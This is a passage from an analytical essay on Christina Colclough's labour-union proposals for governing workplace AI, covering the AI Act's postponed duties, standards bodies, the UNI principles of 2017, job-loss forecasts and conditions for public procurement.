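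None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for employment and the other listed uses. One of the Commission's main reasons was that the technical standards were late. The delay supports part of Colclough's criticism, because workers are waiting for protections that parliament has already passed while standards committees finish their work.

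She was also right that most members of those committees come from business, but her figure of 99.9% was far too high. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported in 2025 that 55% of the members of the European committee on AI standards came from companies or consultancies. The European Trade Union Confederation has the right to take part in European standard-setting but not to vote.

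Although she exaggerated the price of ISO standards, her complaint about access has some legal support. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required free access to several European toy-safety standards, because they form part of EU law. "Privatisation" is still too strong a word for the Act, because elected politicians set its requirements and a supplier can meet them without following the standards. The danger is that a committee writing the detailed standards may decide how much bias is acceptable and present its decision as a technical matter.

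### The case for certification and for speed

Regulators have good reason to put duties on suppliers. If a thousand employers buy the same scheduling program, one thorough check before sale is cheaper than a thousand local reviews, and it protects staff who have no union. Colclough's own account of management strengthens this argument, because managers who cannot explain their software are poorly placed to assess it, and worker representatives would need a lot of training to do better. But a check before sale cannot show how a particular employer will use the program. The Las Vegas app could have passed every technical test and still sent housekeepers back and forth along the corridors.

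Employers also worry about delay. In *Dr. Christina Jayne Colclough reflects on AI Regulations at Work*, a Pondering AI episode from the end of 2023, Colclough expected people to call inclusive governance slow and bureaucratic. She agreed that it would take time, but said the time is needed to prevent harm and to repair it when it occurs. She has also argued that some of the most heavily regulated economies are among the most innovative. That is a fair reply to the claim that regulation always stifles innovation, but it does not show that joint review of every workplace system is worth the delay.

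The workload would depend on how many systems need review. Johnston and Colclough count even basic spreadsheet analysis as an algorithmic system. If every such tool needed impact assessments, a governance body and a decision log, the work would overwhelm most employers and unions. The company that introduces a new system every four months would barely finish one review before the next began. Co-governance is much easier to defend for software that affects pay, shifts, discipline or dismissal, with a short checklist for everything else. Colclough lets representatives skip questions in the guide that are not currently relevant, but she has not said which systems would not need a full review.

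## How her subject moved from platform work to generative AI and public purchasing

Colclough's job title at UNI Global Union began with "platform and agency workers", but the documents suggest that her focus there was broader from the start. Most of her known work at UNI concerned employees in general, and her main demands were in place by 2017. The bigger change was in whom she asked to meet them. At first she mostly asked employers, through collective agreements, and later she also asked lawmakers, and governments in their role as customers.

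### The UNI principles of 2017

Colclough says she wrote two sets of principles in 2017, which UNI Global Union published under its own name. UNI's *Top 10 Principles for Workers' Data Privacy and Protection* barely mentions platforms. The introduction says the gig economy is built on data, and one clause would let workers take their ratings from one platform to another. The rest applies to any employee whose employer collects fingerprints, tracks vehicles or uses data to decide promotions.

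Two clauses anticipate much of what she proposed later. One calls for a data governance body that includes shop stewards, with training for all its members. Under the other, workers could call for a veto on monitoring that might violate their privacy or dignity. The veto would last until the employer proved in writing that the monitoring did not do so and the workers approved it.

Her view of technical standards did change. In 2017, UNI was working with the IEEE, an engineers' association that writes standards, on a global standard for how employers handle staff data. By 2023, she was describing standards bodies as closed and dominated by industry.

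The companion principles on AI, published in Spanish as UNI Global Union's *Principales 10 principios relativos a la Inteligencia Artificial Ética*, are more ambitious and less practical. AI systems would have an "ethical black box" to record their decisions and the reasons for them. They would also have a built-in algorithm called "8798", apparently named after the International Labour Organization's conventions 87 and 98 on the rights to organise and bargain. A system that broke those rules would have to shut down. The document does not explain how software would recognise a violation, which even courts can find hard to establish.

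The AI principles also include a demand to ban lethal autonomous weapons. The English text, UNI Global Union's *Top 10 Principles for Ethical AI*, calls a global convention on ethical AI "the most viable guarantee for human survival", but its introduction does not say what threatens human survival.

Her other work from these years was similarly broad. RadioLabour's *Labour unions and ethical artifical intelligence* (2018) mentioned translation systems and robots in its introduction to an interview with her. A library catalogue files her two-page article *When algorithms hire and fire* (2018) under personnel management and data protection. She also represented unions at the first meeting of the OECD's expert group on AI in September 2018, according to TUAC, the trade union advisory committee to the OECD.

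Platform work mattered mainly as an early warning about algorithmic management. According to a later UNI Global Union guide, firms such as Uber and Deliveroo managed people by algorithm for years before ordinary employers did. Colclough did not drop the subject, since FEPS lists her at an event on platform work in June 2022.

### Teachers and public services

During the pandemic, Colclough turned to schools and public services. Education International, the global federation of teachers' unions, lists her report *Teaching with Tech* under 27 October 2020 on its page *Artificial intelligence in education*. In the federation's survey of its members that year, more than two-thirds of the unions that answered said they were not involved in assessing digital technologies at work. This result supports her complaint that unions had no say, but it does not show how often schools consulted individual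 teachers.

In her union action guide for PSI, from about the same time, Colclough asked who controls the information that a public service produces. She feared a vicious circle in which a private contractor runs a system and keeps the data, so the public authority learns less about its own service and depends more on the contractor's analysis. A city whose contractor runs the bus ticketing, for example, might have to buy back figures on its own passengers.

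The guide, published more than five years before her essay on public procurement, therefore has a section on how governments buy goods and services. She wanted contracts to give authorities at least joint access to and control over the data. She also criticised the World Economic Forum's procurement toolkit for treating employees only as people affected by AI, rather than also as people who could help govern it.

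Colclough had too little evidence to prove her premise that contractors often keep the data from public contracts to themselves. When she asked the European Commission about data in public contracts, an official replied that EU rules cover how authorities buy, not what they buy, and that contracts normally leave rights to the data with the authority. The answer suggested the opposite of her premise, and she could not obtain examples of contracts that dealt with data rights or access. She sensibly asked unions to count the contracts that guarantee access, but her 2025 work on procurement still doesn't include such a count.

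### Language models, determinism and the Luddites

Colclough's fullest remarks on generative AI come from her spring 2023 interview with Pondering AI, a few months after ChatGPT launched. She complained that companies were releasing language models before they were ready, with a disclaimer that people used them at their own risk. When the host mentioned the furore over whether such systems would "take over the world", Colclough talked instead about how hard it had become to criticise technology without seeming to oppose it.

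She blames technological determinism, the belief that technology follows a fixed course and society can only adapt to it. She says consultants promise higher productivity, companies buy because their competitors have, and governments hope technology will solve problems such as climate change. The systems are so complex that few people challenge the claims, so anyone who asks for time to assess a system looks like an obstacle.

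Colclough doubts the promised gains because productivity growth slowed while companies were adopting digital tools on a huge scale. The slowdown is a reason for caution, but it does not show that the tools failed, since growth might have been slower without them.

When people call Colclough a Luddite, she thanks them. The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, and she says they wanted the technology but wanted employers to use it differently. This fits the Nottinghamshire stocking knitters, who had long worked on frames and attacked mainly the employers who cut pay or made shoddy goods. It is less true of the Yorkshire croppers, who finished woollen cloth by hand and tried to keep the new shearing frames out altogether.

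She also worries that employers who manage by numbers stop seeing what people contribute. Her aunt, who ran a conference centre, once rejected a consultancy's advice to dismiss an older accountant. The accountant may have scored lower on productivity, but she remembered whose wife was ill and held the department together.

It is a good story, though the bad advice came from consultants, not software. Narrow measures can mislead people too, and a manager's sense of who holds a team together can hide favouritism. Software makes narrow measures cheaper and easier to apply to everyone. Language models may extend measurement further. In her FES essay, Colclough mentions systems that score workers' speech and writing against customers' preferences. An employer could try to measure the accountant's kindness by scanning her messages, but Colclough would be unlikely to consider that an improvement.

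### The forecast of 300 million lost jobs

Colclough said on the Pondering AI podcast that she had read that language models would eliminate 300 million jobs. "Well, we surely only lose what we let get lost," she said. She wanted policies to give workers the skills they would need as their jobs changed.

The figure almost certainly comes from a March 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that generative AI could expose the equivalent of 300 million full-time jobs to automation. Exposed jobs are not necessarily lost, and the bank expected AI to complement most of the affected jobs. Colclough was right to distrust the headline, but she criticized a stronger claim than Goldman had made.

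She had used such forecasts as warnings herself. The 2017 AI principles say that automated systems could do more than half of human work faster and more efficiently. Her PSI guide repeats a forecast by the British union Unite that automation could put about one in six of its members out of work by 2035. By 2023, she treated such numbers as doom-mongering that offers no solution.

The remedy changed little. The 2017 principles call for company retraining programmes and government help for people who lose their jobs. The PSI guide turns this into a "People Plan", which would oblige employers to pay for training and career development whenever they invest in disruptive technology. It would also help people whose jobs disappear to move into other work.

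So far, nothing like a loss of 300 million jobs has happened. Yale's Budget Lab found no discernible disruption of the US labour market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch (*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market*, 2025).

Young workers may have done worse. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records to study the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. They found that employment fell by 13% in relative terms among people aged 22 to 25, while it held steady or grew among older workers in the same occupations. Economists still dispute how much of the decline AI caused.

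These findings count against the idea that a capable technology must quickly destroy the jobs it can do. They do not show that Colclough's policies would save jobs, because the wider US labour market held up without a general requirement for employers to retrain people. Larger losses could still come later, as AI is improving quickly.

The word "we" in her reply also obscures who gets to decide. If an American bank replaces its telephone line with a chatbot, the call-centre workers in Manila who answered it have no part in the decision. Their union could negotiate retraining with the local employer but could not make the bank keep the contract.

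### One definition of AI for every period

Colclough can apply the same argument to all these technologies because she defines AI in her FES essay by its use of workers' data, not by the type of software. A courier's rating, a teacher's classroom app and a chatbot that scores customer calls can all count as AI.

Data rights may not protect workers from generative AI, which can threaten a job without processing any data about the person who does it. A translator might lose her work to a model that has never held a record about her, so seeing or correcting her data would not help. She would need bargaining over staffing and retraining, which the People Plan covers better than data rights do.

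The essay's most far-reaching proposals are a reversed burden of proof and a right to be free from algorithmic manipulation. The first would require employers to prove that a system causes no harm, since workers cannot inspect it. The Danfoss case of 1989 is a partial precedent. The EU's Court of Justice ruled that an employer with an opaque pay system had to prove it did not discriminate, once a worker had shown that women earned less on average across a fairly large group. Colclough does not mention requiring workers to show evidence of harm first. Without that requirement, a small employer could have to prove that software it rents never does any harm, which is impossible.

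The second proposal would give workers "the ultimate right to reject AI systems at work". Under her definition of AI, this right could cover a program that plans shifts. She does not say whether one worker could reject a system or a majority would have to. At the end of the essay, she describes a narrower right to reject systems that violate workers' rights, which would be much easier to defend.

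Neither this essay nor her procurement texts of 2025 and 2026 discuss AI agents or catastrophic risk.

### Using public contracts to set conditions

In 2023, Colclough said on the podcast Pondering AI that someone could build an algorithm to check whether a company was complying with its collective agreement. She said no such product existed because developing good technology is not profitable. A government can address this through public purchasing, because it can create a market by asking for what it wants.

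In a June 2026 essay, Goudriaan, Colclough and their co-authors write that EU authorities spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, over 14% of GDP. They assume that a significant part goes on digital systems but give no figure. The total also covers things like roads and hospital beds, so public buyers have much less leverage over technology companies than the €2 trillion figure implies.

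A public buyer can set conditions in three ways. It can make something a minimum requirement and reject any bid that falls short. It can award points for quality, so that a more expensive bid can win. Or it can put a duty in the contract, with a penalty if the supplier breaks it. A council buying scheduling software for homecare workers could require records it can inspect, give points for low energy use, and oblige the supplier to change the software if the software treats some carers unfairly.

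The essay's summary names six conditions. The table sets out what each would involve and the main difficulty.

| Condition | What the essay wants | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental accounting | Figures on a system's impact from development to disposal | Suppliers hold the data and may not want to publish them |
| Rights assessments | Published studies, made with citizens' and union representatives before use and updated regularly | Authorities need the skills to judge the results |
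| Transparency | Public information about systems and a way to verify how they work | Suppliers may claim trade secrecy |
| Democratic involvement | A role for employees and citizens in purchasing and development | It takes time and money |
| Fair tax | Companies that receive public money should pay their fair share | EU law limits what a buyer may demand |
| Public ownership | Authorities should consider owning digital infrastructure | It needs investment and technical staff |

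According to the essay, existing procurement law allows all of this, but that overstates what the law permits on tax. EU law requires award criteria and contract conditions to relate to what the authority is buying. An authority can exclude a company that has failed to pay taxes it owes, but generally cannot reject one for legally reducing its tax bill.

The underlying briefing by Colclough and Johnston in FEPS's *Algorithmic Rule* (2025) does not include fair tax or public ownership among its six principles, although it calls well-funded in-house development the most complete solution. Goudriaan and Naranjo had already made public ownership a headline demand in *Europe's Digital Future Demands Public Ownership And Worker Control*, so the public ownership condition may have come from Goudriaan's side.

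The briefing is closer to Colclough's earlier work. Its demands are joint control of data, a role for workers in governing systems, and training for managers and staff. It would also ban suppliers from selling data from a contract or using that data to train their own language models, which is her most concrete proposal on generative AI. The ban would be hard to enforce unless the authority had a right to inspect the supplier's records, because a model's answers don't reliably show what data the model was trained on.

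Colclough and Johnston also want suppliers to store the data in Europe, partly because they doubt that data protection deals with the United States will last. Storing data in Europe would not be enough on its own, because the US CLOUD Act can require American providers to hand over data they control abroad, such as data kept in Frankfurt.

Some of the briefing's numbers are unreliable. It says EU public procurement has grown by 900% since 2009, which would imply a 2009 total of about €200 billion, but Commission estimates from around that time were already above €2 trillion. It also says that data centres in Europe could consume up to 6,600 million cubic metres of water in 2027, but its footnote cites an unrelated mathematics paper. The figure matches the upper end of a well-known estimate of how much water AI will withdraw worldwide. Environmental criteria in a public tender would need much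 better data.

### The objection from cost and competition

Many officials think their main duty is to keep costs and risks down. Every condition adds paperwork for bidders, and a large American company can spread that expense over many contracts more easily than a small European one. Tough conditions could therefore strengthen the companies they are meant to restrain. Competition is already weak, as the European Court of Auditors found in 2023 that about 42% of procurement procedures had only one bidder in 2021, up from about 24% in 2011.

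Goudriaan and colleagues reply that public demand influences what the market offers, so buyers need not accept today's products and prices as fixed. They argue that a system that looks effective now can waste resources and create dependence later. As examples of governments using their buying power, they cite decisions in France and Germany to replace mainly American software with national and European alternatives. They do not report what the changes cost or how well the new systems work.

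Their reply is convincing for large buyers. A single town has little influence over Microsoft, and the briefing for FEPS concedes that contract-by-contract bargaining could produce fragmented rules. Its preferred option is for the EU to make quality criteria mandatory in its revised procurement directive. Common clauses would also help small suppliers, who could prepare one set of documents for many customers.

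Outside the unions, Open Future's *Public Procurement as a Strategic Lever for Digital Sovereignty* (2026) also urges public bodies to use their purchasing power, mainly to help open-source software grow. The European Commission published a package of proposals on technological sovereignty on 3 June 2026 (Freshfields, *Shifting away from dependency*, 2026), the same day as the Social Europe essay. The package is unlikely to be adopted before the end of 2027, according to Osborne Clarke's *EU's technological sovereignty package sets new direction for the digital economy* (2026). Until then, authorities that want such conditions will mostly have to write them into their own tenders.
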